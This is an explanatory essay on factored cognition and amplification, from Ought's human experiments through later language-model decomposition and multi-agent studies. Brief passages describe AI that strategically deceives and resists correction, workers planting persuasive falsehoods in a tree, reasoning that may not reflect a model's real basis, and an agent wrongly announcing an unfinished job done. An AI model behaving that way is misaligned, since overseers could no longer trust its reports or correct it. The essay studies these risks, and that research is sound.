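| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, pieces | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a long list | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Find the kth largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
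| Answer open questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Answer questions with four options | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Summarize a book | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Name a hidden character in a script | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Splitting the text helped most where each piece could be handled separately. It also let weaker models beat stronger ones. On the number task, Llama scored 0.57 when given the text in pieces, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 when given the whole text.

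The exception is the last task, in which the model has to identify the character whose name has been removed from a script. The clues are spread throughout the script, in how the characters talk to and about one another. Llama scored only 0.04 with pieces of 1,000 tokens, and it came close to its whole-text score only when each worker read half the script.

Choosing the best piece size after seeing the results makes splitting look better than it is, much as Ought's choice of settings did for its judges in 2020. Xu and colleagues showed that this matters less here, because testing each size on five sample documents was usually enough to find the best one or come close. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Splitting starts to work better than reading the whole text at once at a length that depends on how quickly a model's performance drops as texts get longer, so that length should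 rise as models get better at reading long texts.

This theory came after practice. Verroios and Bernstein encountered the problem of connections between distant scenes in 2014, and Wu and colleagues described both lost connections and accumulating errors in 2021. The later framework named these problems separately and showed how they combine, which makes it easier to decide what to change when a tree fails. For example, an experimenter can give a manager perfect notes and see whether the answer improves. Ought did something similar when it told judges to assume that all the subclaims were true.

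The theorem cannot settle the dispute about decomposition because it assumes the disputed point, that the loss from splitting a task stays within limits as the task grows. Yudkowsky doubted this for ideas that no worker has time to learn. Experimenters also cannot measure ρ_task directly, since nobody knows what the best possible manager would do with perfect notes. Xu and colleagues had to estimate it from how scores changed with the size of the pieces.

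The assumption about errors also depends on workers being honest. A confused worker who misreads one page usually does limited damage, so the loss per piece can stay small, but a worker who wants a particular answer can lie about only the one page that the whole answer depends on.

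## How the results were read and who turned to theory, 2019 to 2023

Ought published no more factored cognition experiments with human participants after its film-review study of January 2020. Wei Dai asked about the lack of follow-up and what it implied about whether schemes like amplification can work. By September 2025, nobody had replied to him under Evans's announcement. Ought gave its reasons elsewhere, and other researchers drew their own conclusions from the experiments, some much firmer than Ought's.

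### From film reviews to forecasts

Ought does not seem to have been short of money. In 2020 it announced $3.8 million in donations, including $900,000 from Christiano. By October it was building Elicit, a tool for judgmental forecasting, which means making predictions when there is too little data for a statistical model. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) gives the example of whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 ruling on abortion, if President Trump nominated another judge. A forecaster can split this into questions about the president and the court, and put a probability on each.

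Forecasting poses the problem that amplification is meant to solve. A model that imitates forecasters probably won't do much better than they do, and reinforcement learning works badly when outcomes take years to arrive. Ought thought that exceeding human ability would probably require factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate. It called these approaches "yet unproven" and planned to test them on forecasting.

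At first Elicit mostly stored users' notes and turned their estimates into probability curves. Ought expected language models to gradually do more of the work, suggesting single sub-questions and eventually whole decompositions, which users could check part by part. This was a reasonable way to collect examples of how people divide questions they care about. Unlike the earlier experiments, however, it did not test factored cognition, because forecasters could see the whole question.

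Ought then found that the hard part of many forecasts was the research behind them, and it turned Elicit into an assistant that finds and summarizes academic papers. By August 2022, more than 45,000 people had tried it, and about 10,000 used it each month.

That month, Ought's staff took questions from the public in an *AMA*. They recalled that choosing a task for the early experiments had been about as hard as choosing a method. They had considered essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasts. When an experiment failed, they could not tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed "brittle" and unlikely to hold in real use. Having a product with users gave them a reason to pick one task over another.

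Ought stopped its experiments because it could not tell whether factored cognition works, not because it had found that the method fails. This explanation fits the record, since the task, the rules or the software changed with almost every experiment. Building a product only partly solves the problem, however. Ought acknowledged that the features users want may teach researchers nothing about alignment, and that the best way to improve a product may simply be to use a bigger model.

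### Checking the steps

Ought still described Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition. Its essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes two ways to build an AI system. In a process-based system, people understand how the task is divided and supervise the individual steps. In an outcome-based system, developers train everything together based on the final results. *The spectrum* (2022), another part of the essay, gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in a process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, rather than because they had seen many similar telescopes succeed.

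Suppose someone wants to know whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. Elicit could split this into one question about the patients and one about the researchers. To answer the first, it could find paragraphs that mention a placebo, then check whether each paragraph says the trial used one. A small model can do that check, and a person can verify the result in seconds.

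This arrangement is fragile. If developers retrain all the parts together to get higher ratings for the final answers, the part that picks paragraphs may learn to favor whichever ones make an answer sound convincing. Ought expected strong pressure to train this way, because it nearly always improves the score developers are watching. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already outperformed more structured ones.

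The essay describes factored cognition, the reduction of long tasks to short ones that are meaningful on their own, as the fundamental problem in building process-based systems. Ought's case for safety therefore depended on an ability that its experiments had not proven. Literature reviews were a sensible place to start because researchers already know most of the steps, but they give little idea of what happens on tasks whose steps nobody knows.

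### Wentworth's case from ordinary companies

In 2022 John Wentworth argued that nobody needed an experiment to learn how badly people divide problems, because anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people already knows. He presented his essay as a one-sided rant, harsher than his considered view. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but that good intentions don't prevent the trouble. In his view, companies lack good ways to fit the parts of the work together and people who can coordinate it.

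An engineer commenting on the essay wrote that ten people can design a better device than one person can, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until each understands much of what the others are doing. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, or the best way to solve a problem with a chip is to notice that the customer needs something slightly different. The engineer argued that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would never make those connections. This is the same difficulty as in the example of the key and the locked door, and it is better evidence than a general complaint about bureaucracy because it identifies what gets lost, which is the connections between different parts of the work.

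Wentworth also cited Relay, Ought's programming game, as confirmation. A participant had told him that players spent their five minutes each trying to catch up, the shared notes were mostly useless, and people kept repeating work. Eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's own report.

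Wentworth's account matches the record only in part. Turns lasted ten minutes, though he had warned that he wasn't sure of the figure. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes the game as exploratory and not meant to provide substantial evidence either way. Ought did not conclude that people are bad at dividing problems, and players solved at least one puzzle by building on each other's work. A puzzle that one player can finish alone in a single turn doesn't test decomposition. If a few of Relay's four successes were of that kind, they would be less impressive, but its 36 failures still wouldn't be evidence against decomposition.

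Wentworth recalled that Christiano told him about HCH and an upcoming Ought experiment in the summer of 2019, and that he predicted failure. But Ought had finished the Relay games Wentworth describes and reported on them in 2018. The conversation either took place earlier or concerned a different experiment, so his prediction can't count as a forecast of Relay's result.

Rohin Shah made such a forecast before anyone had played. Buck Shlegeris had given the example of the cubes whose digits can be rearranged, which he thought he could probably solve in five hours. Shah guessed that relay players would take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours, which is 1,500 ten-minute turns. He was more hopeful about puzzles that take 45 minutes, but he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the earlier notes, work out the answer, and leave the others to write the program.

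Shah was fairly hopeful about amplification, while Wentworth thought it hopeless. If both would have expected most chains to fail, the failures give little reason to prefer one view over the other.

### Shared goals and free labour

Wei Dai was also sceptical about HCH but thought Wentworth was too confident. He pointed out that, unlike a company's employees, the copies in a tree all want the same thing, and their labour is free, so a tree can use as many of them as it likes just to coordinate the others. Economists who explain why large firms exist, or why monopolies do harm, assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in their models disappear.

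Wentworth replied that much of the difficulty is a lack of information. Even people with the same goal need to know which contributions helped and what others give up for each action. He thought prices would still be useful to a group with one shared goal because they provide this information.

Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, yet they spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then began charging a dollar per "microcovid" (a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease), a price based on what an infection would cost everyone in the house. The arguments largely stopped. The story shows that people who share goals still need information, but also that they can sometimes fix the problem with one simple rule, which is closer to what Wei Dai expected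 of a tree. He answered that working out such costs may be tedious, but that this matters less when labour is free.

Wentworth's other answer was about errors that persuade people. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the assigned question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by a compelling argument. Each reader above passes it on. A tree with ten levels of delegation and five sub-questions per worker contains about 12 million workers, so if one in 100,000 writes such a message, there will be about 120. Readers then have to choose which ones to send further up. Without anyone intending it, the messages that reach the top are the ones people found hardest to resist, whether or not they are true.

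The same worry had come up under Christiano's first description of HCH. Wentworth's version is worse because the tree selects which messages spread, and a bigger tree has more messages to select from. Tightly limiting what each worker may ask and answer should help, since a worker who asked which paragraph mentions a key does not need an urgent message meant for the top of the tree. Wentworth believed that a group of people like himself would watch for the danger and cope with it. He did not expect the same of most people, and he suspected most people would make the same exception for themselves.

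Experimenters could measure this effect by placing a persuasive falsehood at the bottom of a tree of honest workers and counting how many levels it rises. Ought's experiments didn't test this. Everyone in the Mosaic sessions was trying to help, and the liars in Ought's later games always had an opponent.

Shah added, and Wentworth accepted, that every new employee has to learn how an organization works, but if one model does every job, developers only have to teach it a good protocol once. They can therefore use a far more elaborate protocol than any company could. Wentworth thought that if the case for amplification depends on this, testing such protocols on people should be a high priority, and he credited Ought with having roughly tried.

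Shah and Wentworth disagreed about how a much larger group would perform. If each worker can ask two sub-questions, a hundred rounds of amplification and distillation would approximate a group of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Shah expected a group that large to have strategies that no company has. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend a failing idea by supposing that it starts to work at a size nobody has seen.

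### What a failure would show

Shah also thought Ought's results looked so discouraging because the tasks Ought talked about were extremely hard. One example was having a group solve the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them had read, with each person given little time. Success would support an argument for safety, because the group would have gone well beyond what its members know, in steps that people can inspect. Shah did not expect a small number of people to succeed without extra tricks, such as software that reuses earlier decompositions, and their failure would not show that factored cognition is impossible.

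An example with invented numbers makes the asymmetry clearer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that factored cognition can work at the scale amplification needs. If it can, people have a 20 percent chance of passing the hard test and a 95 percent chance of passing an easy one. If it can't, they have a 1 percent chance of passing the hard test and a 50 percent chance of passing the easy one.

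| Test | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 95% | 45% |
| Easy | 66% | 9% |

Shah's point was that failing a hard test is almost no evidence against factored cognition, while failing an easy one is strong evidence against it. Relay was in effect a hard test, since most of its puzzles got too little time for anyone to expect success. The film-review study was easier because experts had chosen claims to suit the method, yet judges still rejected more than half of the true ones. Careless experts were partly to blame, but the test's difficulty excuses this result much less than it excuses Relay's.

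The table covers only the capability claim, not how the tree behaves when a worker lies.

Wentworth granted that people can divide some problems very well, as production lines show. But a scheme that relies on factoring to align AI has to factor every sub-problem it meets, and he thought a single one that people can't divide was enough to make the scheme fail. On this view, each everyday example of bad decomposition counts heavily. The argument is strong if every way of reaching the answer involves such a sub-problem, and weaker if some decomposition avoids it. Neither Relay nor a company's history shows which is true of the problems amplification is meant for.

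### Knowing whatever the machine knows

Researchers could interpret results like these more easily if they agreed on what has to be true for amplification to work. Christiano had proposed a condition in *Towards formalizing universality* in 2019, while Ought's experiments were still running. The condition is roughly that people can trust a question-answering system more than any computation it is matched with. He thought the safety of amplification largely depends on whether HCH meets this condition.

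One can attribute beliefs to a computation that never states them. If a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, but would have output 0 if that number were not prime, one can say the program knows that 113,327 is prime. One can also assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it thinks a certain line is good for Black. Christiano accepted any reasonable way of attributing beliefs, which makes the condition harder to meet.

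The most important case is a program that searches through many smaller programs for one that predicts well, as machine learning does. Suppose the program it finds predicts whether people are lying, using a rule that Bob's eyes twitch when he lies. The tree of people can see from the data that the rule explains Bob's past behaviour and conclude that it is probably true. The tree can then use the rule to make the same predictions, so it has all the information the program used.

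The tree's task is much harder if the winner simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. The simulation implies a great deal about what Alice and Bob will do, but nothing in it is labelled "Alice". The tree has to search for a theory that connects atoms to people and test whether it explains what happens. Christiano did not expect any of his practical proposals to be universal without further ideas.

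No experiment can establish universality, because the definition covers every computation and depends on who is judging. Experimenters could look for counterexamples, though, by building a small predictor whose workings they understand, giving a group of people its data and code in small pieces, and asking about something the predictor evidently relies on. If the group keeps missing it, the experimenters will have found a kind of knowledge that those people can't reach that way. None of Ought's experiments did this. Their participants had to recover what an expert reader knew about a text, not what a program had learned from data.

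The definition of universality also covers the danger that Wentworth later described. Christiano expected that in a large enough group, ideas would spread and compete until the result could be said to have beliefs of its own, and he wanted a universal system's beliefs to be better informed than those too. This is the right standard, but the definition gives no reason to think HCH would meet it.

### Finding the right question

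Rafael Harth took a more direct approach in a series of posts from 2020 and 2021. He defined an explanation of a statement s as a list

(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, sₙ₊₁),

where the last item is the claim that s₁ to sₙ together imply s. Anyone who doubts s must therefore doubt something on the list. For a given person h, each statement also has a difficulty d_h(s), a positive number for how hard it is for that person to verify. Harth called the set of statements together with these difficulties a cognition space.

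In his idealized form of debate, one debater gives an answer and an explanation of it, the other picks an item to challenge, and the first debater explains that item in turn. The judge checks only the last statement, so a debate is as difficult as its final step. This gives the hypothesis an exact form:

- Debate works if, for every question, the correct answer has a tree of explanations in which the judge can verify every end point.
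- HCH works if, for every question, it returns the correct answer.

The condition for HCH is more demanding because the workers must find the explanations themselves, while Harth's debaters are powerful enough to search through all of them. He illustrated the difference with an exercise in linear algebra, which asks for a proof that a certain kind of operator cannot exist. He divided the proof into seven claims, one of which is

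λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.

Anybody who remembers school algebra can check this without knowing what an operator is, and only two of the seven claims need their specialist terms explained. But a person who has never seen the proof has no reason to write down that equation. If one in 10,000 possible explanations is simple enough to be useful, a worker who tries 100 at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding one.

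Harth thought that workers in a tree are badly placed to search because good questions depend on what one has already understood. In his rough model, each answered question increases a person's understanding by a fraction c of what it was, so after t questions it has grown by a factor of

(1 + c)ᵗ.

With c = 0.1, a worker who has time for 60 questions multiplies their understanding by about 300. Someone who thinks for years can ask a million questions and multiply their understanding by more than 10⁴³, even if they gain only a thousandth as much from each one. Workers can ask others for help, but they have to put what they know into words each time, and much of it gets lost. They can also ask which question to ask next, though Harth argued that answering this is about as hard as solving the problem.

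The model shows clearly why a time limit might matter, but its conclusion assumes that each worker starts with no understanding. If notes can pass even part of one worker's understanding to the next, understanding across the tree keeps growing too. Relay's players found such notes useful for some puzzles and useless for others, so c and the losses between workers probably vary a lot between tasks.

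Harth concluded that HCH would probably not become superintelligent unless brute-force search is allowed. He was more hopeful about debate, and gave its idealized form about a 60 percent chance of working. Shah saw no reason to exclude brute force, since 2¹⁰⁰ workers could try an enormous number of bad decompositions. Experiments with people cannot test this, because Shah had about a hundred levels of workers in mind. Even at a combined 150 hours a week, Ought's participants could have filled only about 600 turns of 15 minutes in a week, enough for nine levels if each worker asks two questions.

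Of these accounts, Harth's gives experimenters the clearest instructions. He put the chance at 85 percent that Ought would fail to get people, each working for at most 30 minutes, to solve something like the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook. Before writing the series, he would have said 50 to 60 percent. Ought had already moved on to Elicit, and it reported no such attempt in its later posts.

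Another test, which is easier to run, separates his two conditions. Experimenters could give people who don't know the subject a finished proof in pieces and see whether they can check each piece, then give another group the same exercise without the proof. If people succeed with the decomposed proof and fail without it, the problem is in the search, and debate would be more promising than HCH. Ought came close to the first half of this test when its experts wrote whole arguments in advance for judges to check.

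### Christiano works on paper

In 2021 Christiano's *My research methodology* described a way of working that hardly needs experiments. He wanted a training method that would not produce an "egregiously misaligned" AI, meaning one that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of preventing this depend on what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow, but Christiano wanted a method that works regardless. He would think of a method, then try to tell a plausible story about how it fails. If he found one, he changed the method or started again.

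The Alignment Research Center (ARC), his research group, adopted the same approach. ARC points out that this is fast because it can reject most methods on paper without building them. But ARC may overlook methods that would work because real machine learning models have some helpful structure.

This kind of theory differs from the one MIRI had asked for. Christiano did not begin with a mathematical account of ideal reasoning, and whether a story of failure is "plausible" is a matter of judgement. His method also makes some use of experiments, because they can supply stories that nobody had taken seriously enough, such as the obfuscated arguments that people ran into during OpenAI's physics debates. Once researchers know of such a story, they don't need a larger experiment to know that a method has to deal with it.

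Wentworth presented the change as Christiano's fallback plan in case Ought failed. He recalled asking Christiano in 2019 what the fallback was, and Christiano answering that it was more foundational research. Wentworth was recalling a private conversation three years later, and he seems to have misremembered either its date or which experiment it was about.

Christiano did not wait for the results of human experiments before starting on theory; he was already working on universality in 2019. His $900,000 donation to Ought was announced after the film-review results, and he helped manage the OpenAI team that split up books in 2021. Even so, he may well have lost confidence in human experiments along the way.

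### Experts above, beginners below

Ajeya Cotra argued in the opposite direction the same year. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she proposed that researchers practise on existing models that already are, or could be, better than some people at a particular task. Her most concrete suggestion became known as "sandwiching" because the model knows more about the subject than its supervisors but less than a group of experts. The supervisors try to get the best work they can out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the result.

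For example, a model might answer questions about a scientific paper that it can read in full, while its supervisors see only the abstract. People who have read the whole paper provide the ground truth. This resembles Ought's games with album reviews, but sandwiching can also use gaps in knowledge that already exist, such as when a patient supervises a model that knows more medicine. The main attraction is that researchers get feedback on their methods now. They also avoid one of Ought's problems, because a model doesn't get bored or misunderstand the rules of a game the way a contractor might.

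Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of MIRI commented on a draft by Cotra in March 2021. Cotra had written that if there is a single clean solution to alignment that works for AI of any ability, practical work on current models would probably help researchers find it sooner. Yudkowsky replied that finding such a solution was not possible, at least for the people then working on the problem. On this view, there is little hope of reaching a final answer through either sandwiching or a complete theory. His position had moved some way from the 2014 programme, whose plan was to understand the problem first.

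Yudkowsky's older objection, that good behaviour in tests may not last once a model becomes more capable, applies here too. Cotra's proposal is most useful for finding methods that already fail before anyone relies on them.

Wentworth liked the idea but thought its results were predictable. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. He expected an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two would together. He had seen the same thing with product designers who could program. Companies have long had strong reasons to solve this problem but haven't.

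These examples are fair evidence that explaining what one wants is hard, but weaker evidence that it is hard with a model, which can answer a thousand follow-up questions for almost nothing and draft fifty contracts for the owner to compare. No lawyer would do that at a price the owner would pay. Wei Dai made this point about free labour, and experimenters can test it here.

A commenter also objected to treating sandwiching as an experiment on factored cognition. The supervisors may use any method that helps, including asking the model to criticize itself or training it differently. Success by one of those methods would show that people can get good work from a model that knows more than they do, but not whether the work can be split into small pieces.

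## Language models in place of the human workers, 2019 to 2026

Ought had always meant its participants to stand in for machines. In 2019 it tried giving some of their work to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. One test question was "Where does the river that begins at Shannon Pot end?" GPT-2 had to split this into two questions: "Which river begins at Shannon Pot?" and "Where does that river end?" Ought's program then searched Google for each answer and combined the results. It answered about 30 percent of such questions correctly.

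GPT-2 did worse on numerical estimates, such as the number of cells in a frog. People had broken that question into steps: estimate the frog's volume, estimate the volume of one cell, and divide the first by the second. After training on examples like this, GPT-2 chose the same steps as people 15 percent of the time. That figure may understate its ability, since there is often more than one good way to break down a question. Ought called both results weak evidence that training language models to decompose questions might be promising.

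### Steps that people designed

By 2023 Ought was using better models to answer questions about scientific papers for Elicit. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) began each task with a very simple split. To describe the placebo in a medical trial, for example, a model first found the most relevant section of the paper and then answered from that section. When an answer was wrong, the researchers checked a record of the steps to see whether the model had picked the wrong section or misread the right one. Then they improved the faulty step, often by splitting it further.

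On papers held back for testing, accuracy rose from 25 to 65 percent for describing placebos and from 53 to 70 percent for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment. It rose from 38 to 69 percent for questions about papers on language processing. These are large gains, but people designed the decompositions with the correct answers available to them. Most of the improvement came from helping the model handle long texts.

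Correct answers to sub-questions don't guarantee a correct answer to the original question. Reppert and colleagues cite a study by Press and colleagues in which a model that had answered all the sub-questions correctly still got the original question wrong about 40 percent of the time.

### Are the written steps the real reasons?

A supervisor who reads a model's written steps learns little if the model reached its answer some other way. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question makes the steps a better guide to how the model got its answer. The experiments used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and an early version of Claude.

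They compared three ways of reasoning. In the first, called chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one text. In the second, it writes sub-questions and answers them, also in one text. In the third, the model answers each sub-question in a separate call without seeing the original question, much as participants did in Mosaic.

The researchers then cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the final answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. They also added misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer, and measured how far accuracy fell.

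| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading cues | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Misleading cues did the most damage when the model wrote sub-questions in one text, so the protection came from keeping the calls separate. A user's suggestion can't affect a call that doesn't include it. But separate calls lose useful context. Measured against the 79.7 percent the model scored without writing out any reasoning, they kept only about a third of the improvement from chain of thought.

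This is some of the best evidence that decomposition can help with the trust claim, and it fits Christiano's view that a more guarded system can do less. However, the model call that gives the final answer still sees the original question and any misleading cue in it. The tests also measure whether an answer depends on the written steps, but a model could rely on steps that are misleading.

### A million moves without a mistake

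In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Language models in earlier tests could usually manage five or six disks, which can be solved in 63 moves or fewer, but soon failed with more.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gave each move of a Towers of Hanoi puzzle to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returned its move and the new position, which went to the next call.

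Several calls voted on every move. The program kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other answer. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent and there is only one wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For a task with s steps, the chance of getting every step right is this number raised to the power s. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle:

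| Lead required (k) | Chance of a perfect run if each vote is 99% reliable | If each vote is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

If c is the price of a call and v is the share of responses the program can use, the expected cost is roughly

c · s · k / (v(2p − 1)).

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. If votes are 99.9 percent reliable, a trillion steps would need a lead of only five votes.

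Larger pieces would cost much more, because votes count together only if they agree on every move. If each vote covered 1,000 moves at 99 percent reliability per move, the cost would be about 23,000 times as high, according to the formula. This is a precise reason to split work finely, at least when small steps are available.

Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate on a sample of moves, used the formula to choose a model and a lead of three votes, and solved the whole puzzle without a mistake. They also discarded responses that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confusion. Discarding them mattered most for moves on which several votes were wrong at once.

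One move needed 18 votes. In the sample responses for that move, two wrong votes came from reading the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one. Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why a few moves were so much harder than the rest. A longer vote does not help with such a move if most votes are wrong. If the right answer gets 40 percent of votes and a single wrong answer gets the rest, the right answer wins 23 percent of the time when a lead of three is required and less than 2 percent when a lead of ten is required.

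The result counters one objection to deep trees, that errors must accumulate until almost every long chain fails. It doesn't show whether anyone can find the steps, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the size of each piece. Like the clerks who play chess by Shannon's method, the model calls followed a procedure they were given, but they made mistakes, which voting corrected.

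In a preliminary trial, the model also found the split itself. Some calls to the model proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards what amplification requires, although the model had presumably learned this long-established method from schoolbooks.

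### Letting the model decide how to split a text

Most of the book-summarizing systems used a fixed program to split the text. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split it. The text stays in a computer's memory, and at first the model sees only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code to search the text, split it and call other models on the pieces. The code can store and combine their answers without the main model reading them all. This resembles the pointers Christiano proposed in 2016.

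They tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5 mini answering most of the calls. At depth 0, the main model can search the text with code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call them, and at greater depths those models can split their own tasks further. The scores are out of 100:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
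| Questions about a large program | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions that need several of 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Classify the entries in a long list and add up the results | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Find pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone did badly on the first two tasks partly because the texts were often too long for it. Much of the improvement there came from searching with code, which involves no delegation. The pairs task is better evidence for factored cognition. Its texts were short enough for GPT-5 to read whole, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries. Each extra level of delegation raised the score, whereas Ought had looked for a benefit from deeper delegation in 2020 and not found one. The pairs task had only 20 questions, so the exact differences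 between levels are uncertain.

Depth helps less when the model makes more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3-Coder, an openly available model that often wrote faulty code. On the questions about a large program, its score fell from 66 at depth 0 to 44 at depth 3, as errors at the lower levels spoiled more of the work.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model on 1,000 records of a larger model splitting up texts. This raised the smaller model's scores by a median of 28 percent on four kinds of task unrelated to the training. Christiano's 2018 loop likewise used a second model that learned to imitate how a person chooses sub-questions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter arrangement in which each copy of the model receives only its own sub-problem and returns only an answer, as in a Mosaic workspace.

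### When the model has to find the split

Zhang and colleagues ran one further test that separates finding a decomposition from carrying it out. They gave GPT-5.2 long problems made of many parts that depend on one another. In one condition the model had to work out how to divide them, and in another it received hints about how to do so. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Model finds the split | Model receives hints |
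|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All subjects | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse when it had to work out how to split a problem than when it didn't split the problem at all. It did best when it was given hints about how to split it. The workers could evidently handle the pieces once someone had described how to divide the problem. In chemistry, the hints made almost no difference.

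This is close to the test that Rafael Harth's distinction between debate and HCH suggests. In mathematics and computer science, searching for a useful split was the main obstacle, as Harth expected. His argument that searching is about as hard as solving the whole problem doesn't fit chess and logic, where the model found useful splits unaided. The overall score of 50.6 doesn't show this difference.

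The results also help to interpret Relay. Its players had to decide how to divide each puzzle themselves, and Ought never gave a comparable group a good plan to follow. Relay therefore couldn't show whether the players were bad at dividing the puzzles or at working on the pieces.

### Teams against single agents

An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, such as searching the web or running a program, and decides after each step what to do next. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

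On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On planning in a game, where each action restricts the next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than the single agent. On web browsing, the best team scored only 9.2 percent higher.

The financial questions suited teams because the agents could work on different parts at once. In the planning task, an agent needs to know what the previous actions have changed, and teammates have to compress that knowledge into messages. Splitting a budget between teammates also leaves each one less for reasoning. The engineer who commented on Wentworth's essay about bureaucracies had described much the same problem with dividing the design of a device.

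Kim and colleagues measured error amplification of 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked independently, compared with 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator who checked the work. They also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent was right more than about 45 percent of the time. That threshold is rough, because their statistical model explains about 37 percent of the variation in results. The model was better at picking the best arrangement for a new combination, and did so 87 percent of the time.

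Equal budgets make the comparison useful for a company deciding what to buy, but they also make it a stricter test of amplification than necessary, given Wei Dai's point about free labour. Kim and colleagues' results don't show whether a team with a thousand times the budget would overcome the planning problem.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building an application used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share of the work. This seems to support Wentworth's view that groups become less efficient as they grow, though using more tokens is a much smaller problem than giving worse answers.

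### Relay with machines

Agents that work for hours or days face the same difficulty as Relay's players. A model can take in only so much text, so a long job may take many sessions, each starting with an empty context. In 2025 Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared this to engineers working in shifts, with each new engineer remembering nothing of the last shift. A harness is the software and instructions around the model.

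Anthropic asked an agent to build a copy of its chat website. The agent tried to do too much at once, filled its context window and left features half finished with no notes, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the website existed and announce that the job was done.

Several of Relay's failures recur in Anthropic's accounts, along with remedies that resemble the habits Ought recommended in 2018:

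| What went wrong in Relay | What went wrong with agents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Players spent their ten minutes catching up | New sessions spent a long time getting the program working again | Keep a short progress file and leave the program in working order |
| Long notes gave no clear next step | Sessions attempted the whole job at once | List the features first and build one at a time |
| Players repeated earlier work | Sessions retried approaches that had failed | Record what failed and why |
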